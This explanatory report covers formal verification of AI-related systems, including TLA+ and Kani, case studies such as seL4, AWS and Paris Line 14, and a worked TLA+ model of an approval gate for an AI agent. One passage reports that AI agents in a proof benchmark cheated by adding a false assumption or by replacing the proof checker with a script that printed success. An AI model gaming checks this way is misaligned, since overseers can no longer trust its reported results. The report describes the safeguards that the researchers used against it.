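# Verifying AI systems with formal methods: TLA+, Kani and the limits set by learned components

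## What a formal proof about software says

Formal verification uses mathematics and exhaustive search to show that a computer system can never reach a forbidden state. An engineer first writes a specification, which states what the system must do or must never do, precisely enough for a machine to process. A tool then tries to prove that the system meets the specification. If the system does not, the tool can often produce a run that violates it. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, traces the field back to the 1960s, when people proved small programs correct by hand, and describes the automatic search methods that the three introduced in the early 1980s.

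With any method, the proof is about a description of the system. In *TLA+*, a chapter on the specification language he created, Lamport (2006) compares such a description to a map, and notes that someone driving from Amarillo to Houston wants a different map of Texas from someone looking for helium. If the description of a payment system leaves out power cuts, even a rigorous proof about it does not cover them.

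### An approval gate for an AI agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, an AI system that acts by issuing commands, to run parts of its back office. The agent chooses commands, such as restarting a service or paying an invoice, and sends them to several worker processes, which are programs running at the same time. Because some commands are dangerous, a human must approve each one, and each approval permits exactly one run. When a worker receives a command, it looks up the approval. If the approval is unused, the worker marks it as used and runs the command.

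The design just described is wrong, even though the system is small and the rule is easy to state. Suppose a network fault delivers the same payment command to two workers. Both look up the approval and find it unused, and then both mark it as used and pay. If looking is one step and marking and paying together are another, the workers' four steps can interleave in six different orders, and in four of them both workers look before either marks the approval. On a real machine the gap between the two steps may last microseconds, so the bad orders could be very rare and therefore hard to find by testing.

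### States, steps and behaviours

To reason about such a fault, verifiers need exact terms for what a system does. In Lamport's definitions, a state is an assignment of values to variables. For the gate, the variables might record whether each approval has been used, what each worker is doing, and how many times each command has run. A step is a pair of states, one before and one after. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state for ever.

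Any sequence of states is a behaviour, even an impossible one in which an invoice becomes paid without anyone paying it. A design defines which behaviours it allows by giving a condition on the first state and a rule for which steps may follow. The careless gate allows the double payment, a behaviour with five states: approval unused, first worker has looked, second worker has looked, one payment made, two payments made.

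Engineers call this kind of description a model of the system, but in AI a model is a trained neural network. "We verified the model" could therefore mean either, and the two claims are very different. This report uses *design model* for the mathematical description that a tool explores, *AI model* for the network, and *learned component* for any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than written code.

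### Safety and liveness

A safety invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. For the gate, the invariant is that each approval has at most one run. A single state contains no history, so the design model needs a counter of runs for each approval, and the invariant becomes that no counter exceeds one.

Invariants are a kind of safety property, which is informally a requirement that some bad thing never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition. If a behaviour violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. One of the paper's examples is first come, first served, where the bad thing is serving a request before an older one. This rule is about the order of events, but a designer can usually turn such a rule into an invariant by adding a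 variable that records the order.

A liveness property says that something required eventually happens, for instance that every approved command eventually runs. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, any finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the property holds. A week of logs in which an approved command has not run therefore does not refute the property, since the command might run tomorrow. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, likewise says that a violation of safety shows up in some finite beginning of a behaviour, while a violation of liveness shows up only in the whole infinite sequence.

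The everyday wording of a requirement doesn't reliably show whether it is a safety property. "A human approves the command before it runs" sounds like a demand for something good to happen, but it is a safety property because one unapproved run violates it permanently. "The command runs within ten seconds of approval" is also a safety property, since a log of the eleven seconds after approval can refute it. A requirement that something will happen should include a deadline if monitoring is to detect violations.

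However, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things observes, so a gate that refuses every command would pass any check for double use. The gate's rule of "exactly one run" combines safety and liveness, because it requires at most one run, which is a safety property, and eventually at least one run, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

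Safety and liveness need different arguments. A proof of safety shows that every step preserves some invariant. A proof of liveness typically relies on a quantity, such as the number of commands still ahead in a queue, that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. A claim to have verified the gate may therefore cover only one half of the rule, so readers need to check whether it covers safety, liveness or both.

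### Three kinds of evidence about one function

The *Getting started* tutorial for Kani, a checker for Rust programs, contains a function small enough to show what different methods establish. The function takes a buffer (a row of memory cells) and a length, and should set that many cells to zero. If the length exceeds the buffer's size, the function returns without doing anything. Otherwise, its loop runs one time too many. The extra write usually lands inside the buffer and nothing crashes, but when the length equals the buffer's size, the write goes past the end.

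Testing runs the function on chosen inputs. A test with ten cells and a length of four does not crash. A careful tester would try a length of ten and find the fault, but this relies on the tester thinking of that case. Random inputs are unlikely to find rare failures. Another function in the same tutorial fails only on the number 1023, one of about four billion possible inputs. It passed 10,000 random trials, and a million trials would have had roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting that input. Kani found it immediately. Testing has the advantage of exercising the real program on the real machine, but as Delmas, Hassan and colleagues write in *Kani* (2026), it explores only a finite sample of the inputs.

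Model checking searches every possibility within stated limits. For the buffer function, the tutorial fixes the buffer at ten cells and lets the length be anything from zero to ten. Once the checker is allowed to follow the loop far enough, it finds the bad write. After a repair, the check succeeds for every permitted length, but the tutorial notes that this result covers only a buffer of ten cells, not one of eleven.

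A fault that starts at eleven seems unlikely in this function, but limits do hide faults in other programs. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, describe a short C program that takes and releases a lock inside a loop. Their checker finds no error when it follows the loop once, but finds a violation when it follows the loop twice. Following loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions is called bounded model checking. A tool that does this should be able to report a violation, a proof or an inconclusive result. CPAchecker, a verifier for C programs, reports "true" only if the bound covers every repetition the loops can make. If it finds no violation but the loops could run longer, it reports "unknown", according to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024).

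Engineers accept limits because the number of states grows quickly. A system of *n* processes with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ combined states, so ten workers with five states each could have nearly ten million. Emerson and colleagues call this state explosion, and much of the research in model checking tries to contain it. Engineers usually compromise by completely checking a small instance of a design, such as one with three workers and two approvals.

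Deductive proof replaces the search with an argument that a machine can check. For the repaired buffer function, the argument rests on the claim that *i*, the position the loop will clear next, never exceeds the length. The claim holds at the start, when *i* is zero. The loop runs only while *i* is below the length and raises *i* by one on each pass, so the claim still holds after each pass. Every write is therefore at a position below the length. The function returns before the loop if the length is greater than the size of the buffer, so every write stays inside the buffer. The argument doesn't use the number ten, so the proof covers buffers of every size. A claim that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an inductive invariant, and finding one is often the hard part of a proof.

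For most of the field's history, the difficulty of writing proofs limited their use. Emerson and colleagues recall hand proofs as tedious and too hard to construct for large programs. AI has begun to reduce that difficulty. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 70 properties of real system designs to prove in TLA+ from scratch, and the best agent proved 31. The agents used model checkers to discard false conjectures before trying to prove them, and human verifiers can do the same.

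### How a solver proves that something cannot happen

Many of these tools use a solver for the last stage of the work. A SAT solver takes a logical formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, combines that search with reasoning about arithmetic and other theories. *Propositional Logic*, a page of Microsoft's Z3 guide, explains that a formula is true in every case precisely when its negation is true in none. The verifier therefore writes a formula that is true exactly when the program behaves as its code dictates and at least one required statement is false. If the solver finds values that satisfy this formula, they give a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that breaks the property. If it establishes that no values work, the property holds for every case the formula covers.

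Kroening and colleagues show this with a C function meant to return an integer's absolute value by flipping the sign of negative inputs. CBMC, the engine that Kani uses, turned the function and the requirement that no arithmetic overflow occur into a formula with 221 variables. The solver satisfied the formula in about four milliseconds with the input −2,147,483,648, the lowest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold. Flipping its sign causes an overflow because the result is one more than the highest number the type can hold.

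They had earlier run the same tool on the same function without the overflow check, and it reported "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". This is called a vacuous success, because the code contained no statements to check. A successful result means little unless the reader knows what the tool had to prove.

### Which tool fits which part of the gate

The approval gate has a protocol between processes, some ordinary code and a learned component, and no one tool deals with all of them.

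The protocol is the set of rules by which workers share approvals. Its faults come from timing, as the double payment did, and each worker's code can look reasonable on its own even when the workers fail together. TLA+ is suited to such problems because it describes a design as a starting condition and a set of permitted steps. Its model checkers explore the orders in which those steps can interleave, within limits set by an engineer, and a separate proof system can cover cases outside those limits. None of these tools checks the program that the workers run.

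Ordinary code includes the function that compares a command with the text the human approved and the function that reads an approval's expiry date. Kani checks such functions in Rust, over all inputs within its bounds. Checking every function in the worker with Kani would still not find the double payment, which comes from a race between workers, because Kani verifies only sequential code. Its *Soundness* page lists concurrent programs as unsupported.

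A neural network chooses the agent's commands, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights set by training. TLA+ and Kani are not tools for analysing trained weights, and the weights contain no readable rule such as "never pay twice" for an engineer to check. But the gate's invariant need not depend on the weights. A designer can let the agent in the design model issue any command at any moment, and then show that no approval ever leads to a second run. That result would hold even for a foolish or hostile agent, as long as every command passes through the gate, but it would not show that the invoice should be paid.

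## Deciding what to prove: where verification has been used and what it cost

A team that builds an AI product could list hundreds of statements that should always be true of it, but has the resources to prove only a few. Earlier projects are the best guide to choosing, because many of their engineers recorded what they proved, how much effort it took and what they left out. The effort ranged from a couple of weeks of one engineer's time to about 25 person-years.

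### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Engineers developed its original control software with the B method. In this method, engineers turn the requirements into an abstract mathematical description and prove that it is consistent. They then add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the more detailed version still complies with the specification, until a tool can translate the result into an ordinary programming language such as Ada. The specification has to express the railway's safety invariants, typically that trains never collide, derail over an unlocked switch or go too fast.

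*The big picture* (2021), a set of slides from the makers of the tool Atelier B, traces the Paris operator RATP's choice of the B method for the city's first fully automated line to an earlier automated line in Lyon, where the automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems. The tool was still a prototype, and RATP, the French railways and a research institute spent €3 million over five years strengthening it.

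CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, who said in 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time", and credits the B method with more than 25 years of reliability. CLEARSY distributes the tool for the B method, so it has an interest in the claim. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* describes moving the line to a newer control system, so the safety record is not that of one unchanged program.

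### The seL4 microkernel

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may access. The seL4 team proved that their microkernel's C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. This is a refinement proof, and it covers far more than a single invariant.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine, and it assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. The proof script was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages.

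The seL4 project took about 25 person-years, and the proof accounted for about 20 of them. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years. Much of the work was finding and proving more than 150 supporting invariants. One example is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Proving a property that takes one line to state can require many such invariants.

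Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects. Verification exposed another 144. Most were slips such as typos and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Later changes to the kernel required more proof work. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding single-use permissions for replying to a message affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that other parts of the proof relied on. A design that changes every week is therefore a poor target for this kind of proof. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the result to the kernel's access control and to its binary code, so that it no longer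 depended on the C compiler being correct.

### TLA+ at Amazon, MongoDB and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began using TLA+ in 2011 for much cheaper work. Its best-known use of TLA+ is on DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The invariant for such a system is that it has never lost or corrupted data it has confirmed as saved.

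Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had tested it with simulated network faults, run it under heavy load and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. A model checker running on ten machines found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other work, could cause data loss. The shortest run that showed the fault had 35 steps. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the fault.

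An earlier version of that article, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists the size and result of each specification. Some engineers wrote their specifications in PlusCal, which looks more like ordinary code and which a tool translates into TLA+.

| Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 file storage: network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
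| S3: background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs, some needing 35 steps |
| EBS disk storage: volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | No bug found; missed a liveness bug |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | 1 bug; confirmed an aggressive optimisation |

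The engineers missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because they had not checked liveness. The 2015 article also reports that when colleagues asked how they knew that the running code implemented the verified design, the engineers answered "we do not know".

The engineers also could not predict a kind of collapse that involves no logical error, in which a slow server causes clients to time out and retry, and the retries slow it further. A decade later, Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, rank such failures among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems. AWS studies them mostly by simulation.

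Brooker and Desai also qualify the 2015 article's claim that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ in two to three weeks. As use spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with a language that looks more like mathematics than programming. The early users may have been the keenest, because some learned it on evenings and weekends. AWS teams now also use P, an existing language that the company has helped develop since 2019, in which engineers describe a design as state machines that exchange messages. The S3 team used P to check a redesign that guarantees that a read returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early.

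Verification has also made AWS systems faster. Engineers on the Aurora database used design models in P and TLA+ to find a way to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to 1.5 without weakening any safety property. AWS uses full proof more sparingly, for critical security boundaries such as authorisation and the separation of virtual machines.

Cheng and colleagues name MongoDB and Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB as other databases that engineers have specified in TLA+. MongoDB shows why a team shouldn't copy its invariant from a textbook. Its replication follows Raft, a standard protocol for keeping copies of a log in agreement, and in Raft a committed entry is on the durable storage of a majority of servers. But MongoDB has a faster setting that counts an entry as committed when most servers have it in memory, before saving it to disk. The textbook invariant would therefore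 fail even when MongoDB was working as designed. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that found this behavior in MongoDB's revision history and checked the weaker invariant that a server never reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

### Proofs beneath AI workloads

Some of the infrastructure that AI systems run on now has formal proofs. NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips used for AI, writes some of its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. It ran a proof of concept in 2018. Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's vice president of software security, told AdaCore, which supplies the SPARK tools, that "testing security is pretty much impossible" because it is hard to know when the testing is finished.

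NVIDIA uses SPARK at two levels, according to AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*. For its most critical components, it proves the absence of runtime errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. For root-of-trust code, on which a device's other security checks depend, it also proves that the program meets its specification. The first level is a good place for other teams to start because it doesn't require a specification of what the product is for.

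There is less evidence about cost. NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* cites a consultancy's estimate that Ada and SPARK can cut cost and time by nearly 40% in industries such as aerospace and cars, but the estimate isn't a measurement of NVIDIA's own firmware.

Amazon's formally verified Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart on servers with its Graviton5 processor. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so the proof matters for AI software running in those virtual machines, but not for a network running on a separate AI chip. The older Nitro Hypervisor combined isolation with device drivers and business logic, which made it hard to verify. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers moved the isolation logic into a small separate program. The hypervisor still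 determines which virtual machines to create, but it must use the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data.

"Customers' data stays confidential" is too vague to prove, so the engineers used a property called noninterference. If two states of the machine look the same to an observer before a step, they must still look the same afterwards. This rules out, for example, a program that sets a public value to 1 only when a secret value is 1. Two states that differed only in the secret would look different after that step, and the observer could work out the secret.

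The proof and its mathematical description of the system came to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced the proof in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and to about 330,000 lines in 2026. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase, but they report that the proof so far covers the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. It does not yet cover PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. The result also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, as Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

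### What the successful targets have in common

In nearly all these cases the engineers verified a small critical core. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines, and the largest specification in Amazon's table has 939. Engineers sometimes have to isolate that core first. Amazon had to separate one from the Nitro Hypervisor, and a team with an AI product may have to move its payment code out of the agent before it can prove anything useful.

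The engineers could also state the property exactly, and they knew the interface through which everything else reaches the core. The seL4 proof allows for any behavior by user programs, including buggy or malicious behavior, because they can affect the kernel only through defined entry points. Interfaces with hardware are harder to specify. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (Beyer, Chien and colleagues, 2026), which applied six automatic tools to a security component from Intel, lists dependence on hardware among the main obstacles to verifying firmware.

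Finally, failure would have been expensive enough to justify the work. A train collision, lost customer data or a leak between cloud customers can cost far more than a few weeks of design checking, and sometimes more than years of writing proofs.

These features do not guarantee success, and organisations are more likely to publish the projects that worked. In the 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify the security kernel of a Unix system, which was a good candidate for much the same reasons as seL4. After five person-years the team had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. Proof-checking tools were rudimentary then, so the effort that proofs required was probably a large part of the problem.

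### Will AI make proof cheap enough for ordinary software?

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) says he thinks the cost of verification will soon fall sharply. He calculates that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of C. At that rate, the bugs in most software cost less than the proofs that would remove them. But AI models can now write proof scripts, and their mistakes do little harm because a small, reliable program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann expects the process to be fully automated within a few years. He also expects demand for verification to grow, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

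Later evidence mostly supports the claim about cost. The best agent in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark proved fewer than half of the properties, but they also used agents to prove properties of several database logs that engineers had previously only model checked.

However, some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message. The researchers blocked this by making the specification read-only and rechecking each proof in a clean environment. Kleppmann's argument about the checker therefore holds only if the AI cannot alter the checker, the assumptions or the statement to be proved.

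The best objection to Kleppmann is that most software has no exact statement to prove. In a Hacker News discussion of his article (evakhoury, 2025), the commenter QuadrupleA lists everyday problems that verification does not address, such as confusing interfaces, outside services that change, and customers who are unclear about what they want. Congdon (2025), responding to Kleppmann in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, describes a proof as showing that "the properties you've proven" always hold, but somebody still has to choose those properties.

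Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but says that writing one is far easier than writing a proof. The seL4 figures support him on effort, as the abstract specification took about four person-months. But the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to that specification and 200 to a more detailed one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. People who understood the kernel had to decide what it should do. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it may get such decisions wrong without anyone noticing. Kleppmann considers this risk manageable. That seems right for a rule like "each approval has at most one run", which a person can check in a minute, but doubtful for the specification of a whole office application.

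If proofs took little effort, many more components would be worth verifying, including permission checks and date parsers whose failure would cause only moderate harm. It would still be impossible to prove a requirement that nobody can state exactly, such as that a chatbot's replies should be tactful.

### Choosing a first invariant for an AI product

1. List the effects that the product can have on the outside world and that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions, messages to customers and grants of access. Start with the one whose failure would cost most.

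2. Write one sentence about that effect that must be true in every state, using only facts that the system records. "No approval has more than one run" qualifies. "The agent makes only sensible payments" does not. Give the sentence and a few invented logs to two colleagues separately, and rewrite it if they disagree about which logs violate it.

3. Find the smallest piece of ordinary code that could enforce the sentence whatever the AI model outputs. Then list every other route to the same effect. If the agent also holds the password to the bank account, it can pay without the gate, so take the password away before proving anything about the gate.

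4. Work through awkward events on paper, such as a duplicated message, a retry after a timeout, or a crash between marking an approval as used and making the payment. That crash leaves the invoice unpaid, which the invariant allows. Add a liveness property to cover it, for example that every approved payment eventually either runs or goes to a person for attention.

5. Choose the cheapest method that fits, such as TLA+ for a protocol or Kani for a single Rust function. Allow two to three weeks for a first design model in TLA+, or longer if nobody on the team is comfortable with the mathematics. Keep deductive proof for a boundary that rarely changes and whose failure would cost more than months of specialist work.

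6. Before starting, write down what a successful result would leave open, such as whether the running code follows the design and whether the human approved the right payment. If the failure that most worries the team is on that list, choose a different invariant.

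## Checking a distributed design in TLA+

To check that each approval has at most one run, an engineer describes the approval gate in TLA+ and runs TLC, a model checker that tries to visit every state the design can reach. Yuan Yu wrote TLC despite Lamport's warnings that it would never be practical (Lamport, *Specifying Systems*, 2002).

A first design model has four parts: the variables, their initial values, the actions that change them, and the invariants. *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024) warns newcomers that TLA+ can express more than this, but these four parts are enough to find the double payment.

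### Describing the gate

The engineer first decides which facts to record. The double payment depends on timing, so the specification can omit the payee, the amount and the wording of the command. That leaves three variables: `approval` is none, granted or spent; `worker` records each worker's state as idle, checked or ran; and `runs` counts how many times the command has run.

The specification has no variable for the AI agent. Once the approval exists, any idle worker may act on the command, as if the agent or a faulty network had sent every worker a copy. Engineers can also use TLA+ to model the limits around a real agent, such as OpenClaw, as a later section describes.

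```
------------------------- MODULE Gate -------------------------
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Workers
VARIABLES approval, worker, runs
vars == <<approval, worker, runs>>

Init == /\ approval = "none"
        /\ worker = [w \in Workers |-> "idle"]
        /\ runs = 0

Grant == /\ approval = "none"
         /\ approval' = "granted"
         /\ UNCHANGED <<worker, runs>>

Check(w) == /\ approval = "granted"
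            /\ worker[w] = "idle"
            /\ worker' = [worker EXCEPT ![w] = "checked"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, runs>>

Run(w) == /\ worker[w] = "checked"
          /\ worker' = [worker EXCEPT ![w] = "ran"]
          /\ runs' = runs + 1
          /\ approval' = "spent"

Next == \/ Grant
        \/ \E w \in Workers : Check(w) \/ Run(w)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

AtMostOneRun == runs <= 1
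===============================================================
```

The symbol `==` gives a name to a formula, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there exists". `Init` is the condition on the first state.

`Grant`, `Check` and `Run` are actions, which are formulas about a single step. An unprimed variable (`runs`) stands for its value before the step, and a primed variable (`runs'`) stands for its value afterwards. The formula `runs' = runs + 1` is a statement about two states, not an instruction to a computer. It is true of a step that takes `runs` from 0 to 1 and false of a step that takes it from 0 to 2.

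Lines with no prime restrict when the action can happen. `Check` requires a granted approval and an idle worker. The fault is that `Run` requires only a checked worker, so the worker does not look at the approval again. Each action must also specify the new value of every variable, which is why `UNCHANGED` appears so often. If an engineer omits a variable, the formula allows it to take any value, and TLC stops with an error.

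`Next` is the next-state relation. It joins the actions with "or", so the design allows a step if at least one action is true of it. `Spec` is a single formula requiring that `Init` holds at the start and that every step either satisfies `Next` or leaves all three variables unchanged. The symbol `[]` means "always". Lamport uses the example of a clock inside a weather station to explain why steps that change none of the variables are needed. The temperature can change while the hour stays the same, and a correct description of the clock must permit that.

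### Running the checker

TLC cannot explore a design with an unspecified number of workers, so the engineer fixes the number in a separate configuration file:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT Workers = {w1, w2}
INVARIANT AtMostOneRun
```

Lamport calls this choice of constants a "model" of the specification, which is another meaning of the word. Once the two files are saved as `Gate.tla` and `Gate.cfg`, the command `java -jar tla2tools.jar Gate.tla` starts the search.

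*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how the model checker TLC works. TLC keeps a set of all the states it has found and a queue of those whose successors it has not yet computed. It first puts the initial states in both. Then it repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state reachable from it in one step. It discards any already in the set, checks the invariant on the rest, and adds them to the set and to the back of the queue. The search is complete when the queue is empty.

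TLC adds new states to the back of the queue, so it examines every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. With this breadth-first search, the first violation TLC finds comes with a shortest possible trace, although a shorter one may occasionally exist when several threads run at once. The set of visited states lets TLC avoid repeating work when different orders of events lead to the same state. For example, worker 1 may check before or after worker 2, but TLC explores the resulting state only once.

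TLC first reports a deadlock in the gate after Grant, Check 1 and Run 1, which is likely to puzzle a newcomer because nothing has gone wrong. TLC defines a deadlock as any state with no possible next step. Here the approval is spent, worker 1 has run, and worker 2 can no longer check, so the gate has finished. TLC stops at this state, before it reaches the double payment.

The quick fix is the `-deadlock` option, which, despite its name, turns the deadlock check off. A more careful fix is to add an action that changes nothing and can happen only when the approval has been used and no worker is still in the checked state. TLC then accepts finished runs but still reports a gate that gets stuck halfway.

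With either remedy in place, TLC reports that `AtMostOneRun` fails after five steps:

| Step | approval | worker 1 | worker 2 | runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | idle | idle | 0 |
| Grant | granted | idle | idle | 0 |
| Check 1 | granted | checked | idle | 0 |
| Check 2 | granted | checked | checked | 0 |
| Run 1 | spent | ran | checked | 1 |
| Run 2 | spent | ran | ran | 2 |

A trace like this is easiest to read from the bottom. Run 2 broke the invariant. It could happen because worker 2 was in the checked state, but that state had stopped justifying a payment one step earlier, when Run 1 used up the approval.

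### Repairing the design

The repair is to look at the approval and use it in a single step. This action replaces both `Check` and `Run`:

```
CheckAndRun(w) == /\ approval = "granted"
                  /\ worker[w] = "idle"
                  /\ approval' = "spent"
                  /\ worker' = [worker EXCEPT ![w] = "ran"]
                  /\ runs' = runs + 1
```

Once one worker has acted, the approval is spent and no other worker can start. TLC now finds no violation.

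An engineer could have written the gate this way from the start and never seen the fault. How much happens in one step is therefore the most important choice in such a design model. Lamport suggests that an engineer can consider merging a sequence of steps if all but one of them commute with every other action in the system, meaning that the result is the same in either order. `Check` and `Run` fail this test. Worker 1 can check and then worker 2 can run, but if worker 2 runs first, worker 1 can no longer check. The merged action is acceptable only if the real system makes the two steps indivisible, for instance with a database command that marks an approval as spent only if it is still granted.

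### State explosion

The gate's states can be counted by hand. There is one state before Grant. After Grant, each worker is idle, checked or ran, and these values determine the other variables, because `runs` is the number of workers that have run and the approval is spent if that number is above zero. With *n* workers, the faulty design therefore has 1 + 3ⁿ states. TLC stops at the first violation, so it visits them all only if the invariant is removed. The repaired design has only *n* + 2 states: one before the grant, one after it but before any worker runs, and one for each worker that might run the command.

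| Workers | Faulty design | Faulty design, workers interchangeable | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,050 | 67 | 12 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,402 | 232 | 22 |

Each extra worker roughly triples the number of states in the faulty design. If TLC found 100,000 new states a second, it would take less than a second to check a design with ten workers, nearly ten hours to check one with twenty, and about 65 years to check one with thirty.

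The simplest remedy is to use small constants. In the mailing-list thread *Where is the code for the state space traversal algorithm in TLC?* (2022), an experienced user recommends sets of three elements, or five at most. Small sizes find many faults. When Cheng and colleagues used their AI system, Specula, to check 48 open-source systems, model checking exposed 200 bugs. Breadth-first search found 187, and the median trace was nine steps long. Random simulation, in which TLC follows long random runs, found the other 13. Some faults need longer traces, such as the DynamoDB fault, which took 35 steps.

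Another piece of advice in the thread is to avoid recording the order of events. A variable added to record history should hold only the history the invariant needs. With ten workers, the faulty design has 1,024 states between the grant and the first run. If the gate logged the order in which workers checked, there would be 9,864,101.

A second remedy is to use the symmetry between workers. The gate treats all workers alike, so a state in which only worker 1 has checked is equivalent to one in which only worker 2 has. An engineer can declare this symmetry in the configuration file, and TLC then keeps one state from each equivalent group. The third column of the table shows the effect. But TLC has to consider every reordering of the workers, and twenty workers have about 2.4 quintillion reorderings. If the declaration is false, for example because worker 1 has a special role, TLC could also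 miss faults.

A coarser abstraction can achieve the same reduction without that drawback. The design model can count how many workers are idle, how many have checked and how many have run, instead of naming each one. With twenty workers this also gives 232 states, and the double payment still occurs. Cheng and colleagues' system made a larger simplification in a design model of etcd's library for Raft, the replication protocol that MongoDB also follows. To look for reads that return old data, it replaced the whole leader election with one step that picks a valid leader. That is reasonable when the suspected fault lies in the reads, but it would hide any fault in the election.

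If none of this is enough, the thread suggests Apalache, a checker that represents many states at once as formulas.

### Choosing which faults to allow

A result also depends on the fault model, which is the list of failures the design model permits. An engineer writes each failure as another action. Lamport's example is a protocol for sending data over an unreliable line. One action removes any message from a queue, another sends the last message again, and TLC tries a loss or a repetition at every point where one could happen.

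The gate already covers some failures. Nothing in `Spec` forces a worker to act, so the search includes runs in which a command never arrives or a worker stops permanently. It also includes runs in which the network delivers the command to several workers. It does not include runs in which the network delivers the command to the same worker twice, because a worker that has run never becomes idle again. To cover that case, the spec would need an action that returns the worker to idle.

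Crashes followed by a restart are harder to handle. The repair, `CheckAndRun`, marks the approval as used and makes the payment in one step. In practice, the company marks the approval in its own database but the payment happens at a bank, so a crash can come between the two. A more realistic design splits the step into `Claim`, which checks the approval and marks it as used, and `Pay`, which adds one to `runs`. The invariant still holds because only one worker can claim the approval.

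Now suppose a worker can crash after paying but before recording the payment. When it restarts, it finds its claim and no record of a payment, so it pays again. The trace is Grant, Claim 1, Pay 1, Crash 1, Pay 1. It has five steps, like the original fault, but needs only one worker.

The designer must decide whether a restarted worker retries the payment. If it never retries, a crash just before Pay leaves an approved invoice unpaid. If it retries, the bank must recognise the repeated payment, typically from a unique identifier, so the invariant depends on the bank as well as the gate. The design model should state the bank's check as a condition to make this dependence visible.

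In the retrying gate, every crash can add another run, so `runs` could grow without end. Cheng and colleagues' system handles this kind of problem by wrapping the crash action in a counter with a limit. Setting the limit to zero turns crashes off, which is useful for a first check. Any statement of the result should include the limit, because a design that tolerates one crash may still fail after two.

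### Fairness and liveness

All the checks so far concern safety, and a gate whose workers never act would pass them. To check that an approved command eventually runs, the engineer adds a liveness property to the repaired design:

```
Served == (approval = "granted") ~> (runs = 1)
```

The symbol `~>` means "leads to", so whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true then or later. If the engineer lists `Served` under `PROPERTY` in the configuration file, TLC reports that the property fails. The counterexample is a run in which the human grants the approval and then nothing else ever happens, which `Spec` allows.

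The missing piece is a fairness condition, an assumption that the system does not neglect a possible action for ever:

```
FairSpec == Spec /\ WF_vars(\E w \in Workers : CheckAndRun(w))
```

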